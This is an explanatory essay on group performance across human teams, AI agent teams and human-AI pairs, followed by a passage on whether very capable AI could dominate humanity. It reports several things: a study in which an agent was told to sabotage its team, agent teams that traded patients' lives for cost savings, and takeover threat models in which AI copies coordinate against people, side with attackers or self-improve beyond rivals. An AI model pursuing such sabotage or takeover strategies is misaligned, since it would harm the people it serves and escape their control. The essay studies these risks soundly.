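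Together, the eight teams solved 35% of the problems, which is lower than one might expect. If every problem were equally hard and the teams succeeded independently, eight teams with a 0.19 chance each would solve 1 − 0.81^8, or about 81%, of the problems. Several teams could solve some of the same problems, but most problems were too hard for all of them, at least in the time available, so more teams of the same kind would have solved few additional problems. The model added none, because it solved only problems that at least one team had also solved.

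AI models have improved a great deal since then, and a current model would almost certainly beat the same teams. By October 2025, AI models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. After the contest, the institute had estimated the human level on the full collection at between 30% and 50%. By October it had also started on a fourth tier of problems, which Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* describes as challenging even for academic mathematicians. The MIT contest included no problems from that tier.

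School-level competition no longer separates the best AI systems from one another. The newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported that in July 2026 an AI system scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the first perfect score by a machine.

AI now also proves results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Epoch AI's newest benchmark, from September 2026, consists of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open the month before. A system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, and a computer checks the proof. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

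### Fixed rules and open-ended work

Every contest in this section has a clear goal, a time limit and an agreed way to decide who did better, and everyone starts with the same information. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that human experts no longer outperform AI on any test that is text-only, quick to complete and easy to grade.

Much of the work in organisations lacks all three. A team developing a drug has to decide which disease to work on, run experiments that take months, and persuade regulators and investors, and it may not learn for years whether an early choice was wrong. An AI system could still do some of the reasoning faster. But a group in a five-hour contest can't use its other advantages, such as running many experiments at once, learning from failures or bringing in someone with a missing skill.

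The best performer in one field may not be the best in another, even on tests with fixed rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, but on Epoch's software engineering index it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

The mathematics shows that open-ended work can become more like a contest when there is a clear test of success. An open Erdős problem may need an idea that nobody has had, but a computer can check a finished proof, so AI systems can try many approaches and discard the failures without waiting for a human opinion. A historian arguing about the causes of a war has no such check, and a company entering a new market has to wait for its customers to decide.

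## Teams of AI agents and teams that mix people with AI

Anyone with a capable AI model and enough computing power can run a thousand copies of it. A contest between people and a very capable AI system may therefore be a contest between two groups, as it already was when Google used several Gemini agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) on the programming finals problems. Groups of agents also have process losses. Some resemble those of human groups, and others arise because copies of one model are far more alike than any two people.

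### Copies that fail together

Copies of a model have learned the same things, so they tend to get stuck on the same problems. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in half of a test and no chance of solving the rest, for an average of 30%. Lorge and Solomon's formula, applied to that average, predicts that five copies will solve 83% of the problems between them. The true figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5), or about 49%, and adding more copies can't raise it above 50%.

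Copies of an agent can also crowd onto one resource and leave another unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had nine jobs and a choice of two resources, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. When all the agents could see a record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger resource in all 24 trials, so six jobs got done and the smaller resource went unused. Each agent was very likely to make the same choice given the same information, which was enough to account for the average loss without any agreement between them.

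As one remedy, the researchers tried giving each agent a private random number and sending those with a number below 0.22 to the smaller resource. If nine agents with one job each followed that rule, and those with higher numbers all chose the larger resource, they would complete about 7.4 of a possible eight jobs on average. People's choices already vary somewhat without such a rule, because people differ in habits and experience.

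### Teams that average out their expert

Different models fail on different problems, so a mixed team ought to do better than a team of copies. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four models in each team, most of them different from one another. Each model first answered alone. The team then held four rounds of discussion, and the majority view afterwards became its answer. To measure how far a team fell short, the researchers used the relative synergy gap:

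relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

A gap of zero means the team matched its best member, and a gap of 20% means it lost a fifth of what that member could have achieved.

The size of the gap depends heavily on who counts as the best member. On exam questions, Pappu and his colleagues let the best member change from one question to the next, so their benchmark is the share of questions that at least one member got right alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, that share was 47.5% and the team scored 28%, a gap of (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41%. But the best single model, GPT-5, scored 29%, and the gap measured against it is 3%.

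| Test | Best single model | Team that didn't know the expert | Team that knew the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

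In the paper's own figures, teams that didn't know who the expert was lost 6.3% to 41.1%, although the paper is best known for reporting that range for teams that did know. By the same formula, teams that knew lost 4% to 24%, and they beat the best single model on four of the five tests. However, the researchers used the right answers to name an expert for each question, which is help that no ordinary team gets.

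The benchmark is also too high because it counts lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so at least one of four models guessing at random would be right 68% of the time, and no discussion could reveal which one. Overall, ordinary mixed teams did about as well as their best model on four tests and clearly worse on the fifth, a mathematics test on which two of the four members scored below 40% alone but their votes counted as much as the others'.

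An older exercise gives stronger evidence that agents waste expertise. Teams ranked 15 pieces of equipment by their usefulness after a crash on the moon, and their error was the total number of places the items were from their positions in NASA's ranking. One agent had NASA's reasoning, and the others knew that it was the expert. The expert alone had an average error of 14.8, while its team had an error of 25.4. When all four agents had NASA's reasoning, the error was 16.2, so discussion did little harm among equals and the damage came from mixing an expert with non-experts.

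The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because the other agents sought compromise instead of deferring. In one, the expert explained that the portable heater belonged low on the list, partly because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point and then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams fell further short of their expert when non-experts proposed more compromises (a correlation of 0.55) and did better when non-experts deferred more. According to studies that Pappu and his colleagues cite, human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

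Telling agents to "copy the expert exactly" reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still worse than the expert's 13.6 in that comparison. Teams of four did worse relative to their expert than pairs did, and teams of eight did worse still. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the result barely changed, presumably because the others' habit of compromise diluted bad advice too. Pappu and his colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes this habit, but they haven't tested this. The ranking exercises used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, that were well behind the best models even in 2025.

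### Work that agents can divide

Other experiments have found large gains from using several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents assigned work by a lead agent, agents debating as equals, and agents with a lead who also had some direct discussion with each other. All had the same tools and roughly the same total amount of computing, so each member of a team could use less than an agent working alone. This is like comparing human teams by total hours worked instead of elapsed time.

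| Task | Best kind of team, compared with one agent | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory filings while others looked at the news or the accounts, and a lead agent put the findings together. The share of tasks done correctly rose from 35% to 63%. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials, craft the object. Teams split these steps between agents anyway and used up their budget on messages. (Each model attempted only 20 of the software and command-line tasks, so the small differences there mean little.)

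Kim and his colleagues also found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A more capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while the work of coordination stays the same. But 45% isn't a firm limit. On the office tasks, a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and agents debating as equals still did slightly better. The financial tasks were both hard for a single agent and easy to divide, so it's hard to tell how much each of these properties contributed to the gain. Their full statistical model explained 37% of the variation in performance.

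Hunting for software flaws is even easier to divide. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described experiments on groups of its Claude agents. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of that work, reports that 45 agents sharing a forum found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents working separately found 21. The coordinated agents also used about four times as many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and about half the flaws they found were in code that the separate agents were not told to search. On the same code, the cost per flaw was about equal. Both groups found 12 of the same flaws, so the separate agents found nine that the coordinated ones missed.

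The largest successes so far are formal proofs, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents and one researcher produced in 11 days. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair.

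A large proof suits a big team because it splits into thousands of smaller statements. Once the agents have fixed the exact wording of a statement, one agent can rely on it while another is still proving it. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show the plan that Axiom gave its agents, which divided the proof into about a hundred milestones. Lean accepts only correct proofs, so nobody has to discuss or vote on whether a piece is right. This means a weak agent can't talk an expert into a compromise, though it can still waste effort.

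Even so, dividing the work took some organisation. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that early attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of which statements still needed a proof. In a later experiment, one lead agent and 999 helpers used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes, and reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them.

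The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, but this doesn't measure the value of having more agents, because the second team also used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (intermediate results) that the first team had already proved. If the first team had 50 agents, the second had twenty times as many for that ninefold gain in speed. Neither Anthropic nor Axiom ran a single agent for comparison, which would have been slow because 28.7 hours of work by 1,000 agents adds up to more than three years for one.

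How much a team can speed up a project depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If a share *s* of the work cannot be split and *n* agents divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, ten agents finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents only 9.9 times as fast. A project led from Tsinghua University has formalised four theorems from the classification of finite simple groups. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the proof of one theorem contains 30,298 statements, with a longest chain of 458 that each depend on the one before. That is an average of 66 statements for each link in the chain, so much of the proof could be worked on in parallel. The actual speed-up from doing so was only 4.2 times, partly because changes that could affect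 the whole project had to be made one at a time.

Coordination takes computing power as well as time. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens teams of agents used to build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger ones, while the total kept growing. These figures cover only token use, so a larger team could still be worthwhile if it built something better.

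### Problems that nobody owns

When a team divides up its work, it can end up with no one responsible for the whole. People are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in Claude models by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. The single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

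The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even a program that treated only those 27 would cost (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100, or $1,445 per patient.

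With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams missed about 16 more of the 28 patients than a single agent did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, and 5 or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's general ability didn't predict how safely its teams would behave.

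Team members usually stuck to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing the problem and attempting repairs, the difference was 4 points.

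That analysis is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random and the AI model that coded the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well. Changes to how the teams were organised provide better evidence, since the researchers controlled them. Putting one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system, and having the manager write down what safety required, brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

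A team that misses more patients also spends less, so these teams made a different trade-off from single agents rather than simply being less competent. A careful person would reject that trade-off, but ordinary performance tests could fail to detect the problem or even give these teams higher scores.

Coordination is harder still when agents serve people whose interests conflict. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person but drew on the same limited resource. In one of their four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and all the agents shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving everybody achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

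Larger teams did worse. Their lower scores were associated mainly with spending on jobs that never finished, and also with agents that started late or never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent helped at every team size. Teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when their lead was told to rank jobs by value.

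Communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. Agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have contained most of the information they needed. When teams with direct messages failed, it was often because an agent didn't act on what it knew. For most of the patients these teams missed when information arrived in pieces, the agent handling the case already had all the facts. Telling every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on whatever it learned and finish before ending the call raised the success rate to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

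The problems in these experiments have ordinary organisational remedies, such as appointing a leader, setting clear priorities and making someone responsible for the result. Anthropic similarly found that agents cooperate well when one uses another as a tool, with a definite request and answer, but badly when they work as equals with their own goals. Human organisations took a long time to develop their remedies, but a developer can give better instructions to a thousand agents at once.

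### When people work with AI

A person working with an AI system is also a small group, so we can ask whether it beats its best member. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. In the terms used for human groups, these combinations usually lacked a strong advantage.

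Across all the experiments, combining people with AI helped when the people were better to begin with and hurt when the AI was better. In a study of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In a study of identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who know a subject well can probably tell when to overrule the AI, but others will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The non-experts in Pappu's teams had much the same problem.

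Combinations of people and AI also did worse on decisions than on creative work such as writing, although only about a tenth of the results involved creative work. Most of the AI systems studied were much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, people will add less as AI overtakes them at more tasks, unless they do a separate part of the work instead of second-guessing the AI's answers.

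Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested a more open-ended task in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned 776 professionals to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side, and experts rated the proposals.

| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI |
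|---|---|
| A pair without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 higher |
| A pair with AI | 0.39 higher |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague to someone who already had AI hardly changed average performance. The AI also seemed to supply some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI proposed a more even mix. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth, which may matter more than the average to a company that will develop only its best idea.

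These comparisons are with the average person's proposal. If two people had worked separately and the company had picked the better of their proposals, the chosen proposal would have averaged about 0.56 standard deviations above a single person's, more than any of the three results in the table. That assumes the company could recognise the better proposal, which isn't easy with a new product. The experiment also had no proposals from AI alone, so it can't show how much people contributed to the proposals they wrote with AI.

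Adding people to a group of agents can help for a different reason. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose between routes that became slower as they filled up. After the same warning, the agents tended to avoid the less crowded road and the people tended to take it. Mixed groups had less total travel time than groups made up only of agents, perhaps because the people's choices were more varied, although the experiment couldn't isolate that cause. In groups with many agents, the agents had longer journeys than the people, and 129 of the 240 people averaged under an hour while none of the agents did.

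In the formal proofs, people mostly set the direction and settled doubtful cases. When the Tsinghua system can't resolve something, such as a possible error in a published paper, it stops and refers the question to a person. No researcher directed the agents in Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but people had chosen the 60 statements to prove and built the tools.

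## Whether very capable AI would dominate groups of people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that an AI far more intelligent than people would defeat humanity in any serious conflict. Critics doubt that intelligence gives an AI that much power, or that people would face such a system without help.

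To dominate, in the sense that matters here, is to get one's way reliably against the organised opposition of others, across the matters that decide who holds power. A chess program that beats everyone at chess dominates nobody in this sense. The case that AI could do it has five premises:

1. Ability above the highest human level keeps improving performance.
2. Groups of people cannot make up the difference through numbers and division of labour.
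3. AI systems would themselves be numerous, fast and well coordinated.
4. People would have no comparable AI on their own side.
5. Better thinking turns into control over people and resources.

All five concern whether AI could win, and leave open whether it would ever try.

### Whether ability has a ceiling

The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that machines can keep getting more intelligent far beyond the human level. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he looked for a definition of intelligence that would allow fair comparisons between machines and people. His measure, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, is how efficiently a system learns new skills on unfamiliar tasks. In March 2026 he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion. A learner converts experience into skill,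 and it can't extract more than the experience contains. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little visible difference once the ball is nearly spherical. He grants that machines will have more speed and memory, but thinks people can get much the same benefits from computers and other tools.

Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but thinks the rest of Chollet's post is mostly wrong. Smith is more sympathetic and suggests that people may already be close to the limit in everyday judgement, since the mathematician Terence Tao would probably sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. But lunch is a poor test, because most people choose a decent restaurant and a perfect choice would be only slightly better.

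Coin flips show how such a limit works. Yudkowsky used them in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an answer to an earlier essay in which Chollet had denied that general intelligence exists. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

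After a couple of hundred flips, the estimate will be close to 73%. Someone who then always bets on heads wins 73% of the time, and a genius can do no better, because the rest is chance.

Suppose the flips keep repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, so someone relying on it always bets on tails and wins two-thirds of the time. A person who notices the sequence wins every time. Extra intelligence helps with errors caused by missed patterns, but not with errors caused by chance. Chollet is right that a limit exists, but both the limit and its distance from current human ability vary by task.

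In chess that distance was large. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human Elo rating ever as 2882 and puts the best programs above 3600. A gap of 718 points gives the human an expected score of about 1.6%, though the gap is approximate because programs and people mostly play in separate pools. Mathematicians were evidently far from their limit too. Smith reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

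Even near the limit, a small gain in accuracy can matter a great deal in a long plan. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. The longest plan with at least a 90% chance of success therefore has

*n* = ln 0.9 / ln *p*

steps, rounded down.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Longest plan with a 90% chance of success |
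|---|---|
| 90% | 1 step |
| 99% | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 1,053 steps |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% allows plans ten times as long with the same chance of success. The gain is much smaller if steps can also fail through bad luck. Suppose people fail at 2% of steps, half the time through error and half through bad luck. They would have about a 90% chance of completing a five-step plan, while a planner who never made an error would have the same chance of completing a ten-step plan. People can also often see that a step has failed and try again, which makes accuracy less important.

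Chollet's earlier essay also argued that if intelligence were decisive, the rare people with exceptional IQs would take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that people are too alike for this to show much. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as anyone else's, or 10,000 times as fast, and he could not have had a complex mental ability that others lacked altogether. If an ability needs ten genes, and half the population has each one, only (1/2)^10 of people, or about one in 1,000, have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favour the combination much, so the complex abilities that evolve are ones nearly everybody shares.

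An anecdote in *Returns to intelligence* seems to suggest, by contrast, that human ability varies very widely. An MIT student once designed a puzzle of 14 wooden pieces that form a cube four units across. Drake Thomas heard about it decades later, stared into space for two hours, went to bed, thought for another hour in the morning and wrote down a correct solution. The story is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because people may differ hugely by everyday standards and still be much alike compared with the machines that could be built. One commenter objects that solving a puzzle is not evidence of what such ability would achieve in the world.

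In the studies of gifted people, results mostly kept rising up to the highest level the tests could measure, but these studies can't show what happens beyond it. Evidence about higher levels comes from machines. It is strong for games, mathematics and programming, but much thinner for politics and business, where chance plays a larger part.

### Whether numbers can make up the gap

Organisations already do things that no individual can. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes how. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any of its doctors could, because doctors specialise. Members of a group also teach one another and catch each other's mistakes.

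Most of the experiments that AI Impacts cites compare a group with a typical individual instead of an exceptional one, which makes them weaker evidence that groups could compete with very capable AI. In a 1952 study, groups did better than individuals at Twenty Questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In a 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Solvers can work on different corners and check one another's answers, while people making a crossword have to fit every word into a single design.

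Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the work divides into thousands of parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. He thinks business strategy is more like Go than airliner design, and that companies often have worse strategies than their smartest employee would choose. A company also can't make its employees think faster by hiring more of them.

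Yudkowsky argues that companies lack efficiency, in a sense that Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines in two parts. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. The short-term prices of heavily traded shares come close to this, since hardly anyone can reliably predict large changes in them. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as the best one you can think of. A casual chess player should treat a modern chess program as efficient in this second sense, because if it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player has almost certainly missed something.

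Companies fail the second test because investors can see better strategies than the ones companies follow. When a company fires its chief executive, its share price often jumps, because investors had known for years that the company was making a mistake. A superintelligent AI, as Yudkowsky imagines it, would not follow a strategy that people could see how to improve.

This difference is real, but it doesn't show that a company or a country would lose to a very capable AI. One commenter on the definition notes that efficiency is sufficient for many of the effects people care about, but necessary for almost none of them. A company can make obvious mistakes and still crush its competitors, and an AI can make them and still be dangerous. AI Impacts adds that efficiency is relative, so an organisation could be efficient compared with one person but not with a market. No existing AI would pass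 the efficiency test for people and the world in general. According to Yudkowsky, even the best chess programs sometimes make moves that an expert with enough time could improve on. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense.

Yudkowsky also cites Garry Kasparov's 1999 victory over "the World" as evidence that human brains combine badly, since Kasparov's opponents together had thousands of times as much brain matter as he did. But the World lost from a position it could have drawn, and a later World team did draw with Magnus Carlsen. AlphaGo's win over a team of five Go champions would have been a better example.

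Humanity as a whole is a much larger group than any of these, and it is uncertain how much its size helps. Readers discussed this in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). One reader estimated that between 1800 and 2000 the number of scientists grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while the number of important advances per scientist fell by about as much. If so, total output hardly changed. The estimate is rough, because the reader guessed the number of scientists from the number of journals.

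Another reader, who had done experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought that scientists had made the easy discoveries first. The original experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, was to make some graphene, attach a few wires and take measurements. A few years later, a publishable experiment could require a sandwich of graphene and boron nitride, with wires in exact positions and every surface perfectly smooth. If science gets harder as it advances, modern scientists may be just as useful as earlier ones, and progress would have slowed badly without them. A hundred million AI scientists would then face the same harder problems.

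Groups of people can therefore make up for a gap in ability when the work divides well and each part has someone in the group who can do it. These conditions are unlikely to hold when success depends on an idea that nobody in the group would have.

### A population of copies

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists now. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, describe a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could solve problems that people never would, just as people solve problems that other animals can't.

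Different forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. Someone who thinks and types ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at ordinary speed will find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom says the forms differ in "direct reach" for this reason, but have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually build the others.

Digital minds have advantages in all three respects. Bostrom estimated that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons. Developers can also add more hardware and edit the software, and copies of one system could all have the same goals.

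Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks that numbers alone would be enough. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes that AI systems are about as capable as skilled people, with no superhuman abilities at all. His argument starts from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level system can then use the same computers to run a great many copies:

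number of copies for one year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year

Suppose training an AI takes 10^30 operations and running each copy takes 10^14 operations per second. One copy would use about 3.15 × 10^21 operations in a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds), so the computing used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate, for a system arriving around 2036, is several hundred million copies. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

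The result depends heavily on how much computing training takes compared with running a copy. If training took 100 times less computing and running a copy took the same amount, there would be about 3 million copies. Karnofsky's first generation of copies would also be a small minority of the world's workers, so his argument works only if they grow in number quickly or are much better organised than everyone else.

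AI systems can make up for being fewer than people by working faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies working day and night at 100 times human speed would do as many hours of thinking as about 420 million people working 40 hours a week. He adds that the physical world, or the software the copies use, might not respond fast enough for them to work at full speed.

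One of the main disagreements is how much that would slow them down. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast, even if they couldn't do new physics or biology experiments. By Amdahl's law, that assumes only about 2% of the work wouldn't speed up. He was writing about AI research, much of which happens on computers. In drug development, where patients take months to respond to a treatment, that share would be far higher.

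Experiments with teams of AI agents have shown that copies don't automatically coordinate well. They can all try to use the same resource, leave problems for one another to solve, and make the same mistake. A commenter on an article in The Argument imagines millions of digital Einsteins thinking millions of times faster than people. They would get through an enormous amount of physics, but without some source of variety, they might all pursue the same failed idea, as Einstein did when he spent much of his later life on a unified theory that never worked.

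These problems reduce what a population of copies can achieve, but probably not enough to make the copies harmless. A thousand agents have reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just over a day, and better instructions fixed several of the failures that researchers found in smaller teams. Of the five premises, the one about numerous, fast and coordinated AI has the most support from existing systems.

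### Whether people would have AI too

The champions who faced AlphaGo had no program to help them, but in a real conflict people would use whatever tools they had. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman therefore think the relevant comparison is between people assisted by AI and AI that pursues its own long-term goals, rather than between unaided people and AI.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term from long-term goals. An AI with short-term goals produces something people can judge, such as a program or a design for a bridge. An AI with long-term goals follows a strategy that may take years to produce results, and until then nobody can be sure the strategy is good. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. The firms' engineers are equally good,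 so the second firm has an advantage only if AI is also much better than people at long-term strategy, which Barak and Edelman doubt it would be.

They were writing when AI models trained by trial and error had rarely succeeded outside games. Agents now work on projects for days at a time, which makes it harder to separate short-term systems from long-term ones. An agent writing a formal proof has to plan far ahead, even though a computer can check the finished proof.

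The example of companies supports the objection. Yudkowsky explains that a large company can't do as it likes, because it has to deal with other companies of the same size, governments, trading partners and public opinion. The people involved are as intelligent as the company's own staff and think just as fast. A company would be much more dangerous if it were the only organisation in the world. Similarly, an AI system surrounded by others of equal ability would have far less freedom than one without rivals.

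Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems protects people only if some of the systems are on people's side. If the systems share goals that differ from people's and would cooperate with one another, what matters is the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of the humans, not how many companies own them.

People would therefore be safer if their AI systems were unlikely to all turn on them at once. Suppose a country relies on three systems, and each has a 10% chance of siding with an attacker. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.1^3, or 0.1%. If they are copies of one model that make the same choice, the chance is 10%. For systems from different companies, the chance is probably in between, since the companies use similar training methods and much the same text.

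One developer could also pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky points out that a lead that seems short to humans could be long for a fast machine. At 100 times human speed, a system with a two-month lead over its nearest rival has almost 17 years of extra thinking time. Whether it could use that time to increase its lead depends on how much further it can improve itself by using the ability it has just gained, which Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

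In a simple model, an AI first improves itself by 10 points on some scale of ability, and each improvement makes possible another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain is

10 / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the system gains 20 points in total, and if *r* is 0.9, it gains 100. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue unless something outside the model stops them. A rival two months behind could soon catch up with a system that stopped after gaining 20 points, but might never catch up with one whose improvements kept getting larger.

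In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier objected that their case depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book does little to defend. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that it doesn't depend on one. But if progress is gradual, people will have AI systems nearly as capable as the most dangerous one, so Harms's answer holds only if those systems are untrustworthy or of little use for defence.

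Barak and Edelman think AI systems on people's side could be very useful. AI could help people write software and prove mathematically that attackers can't break into it, which would also protect against human criminals. For now, several companies have models of similar ability, so people have comparable AI on their side. That could change if one company pulled ahead, or if the systems people relied on were all unreliable in the same way.

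### From thinking to control

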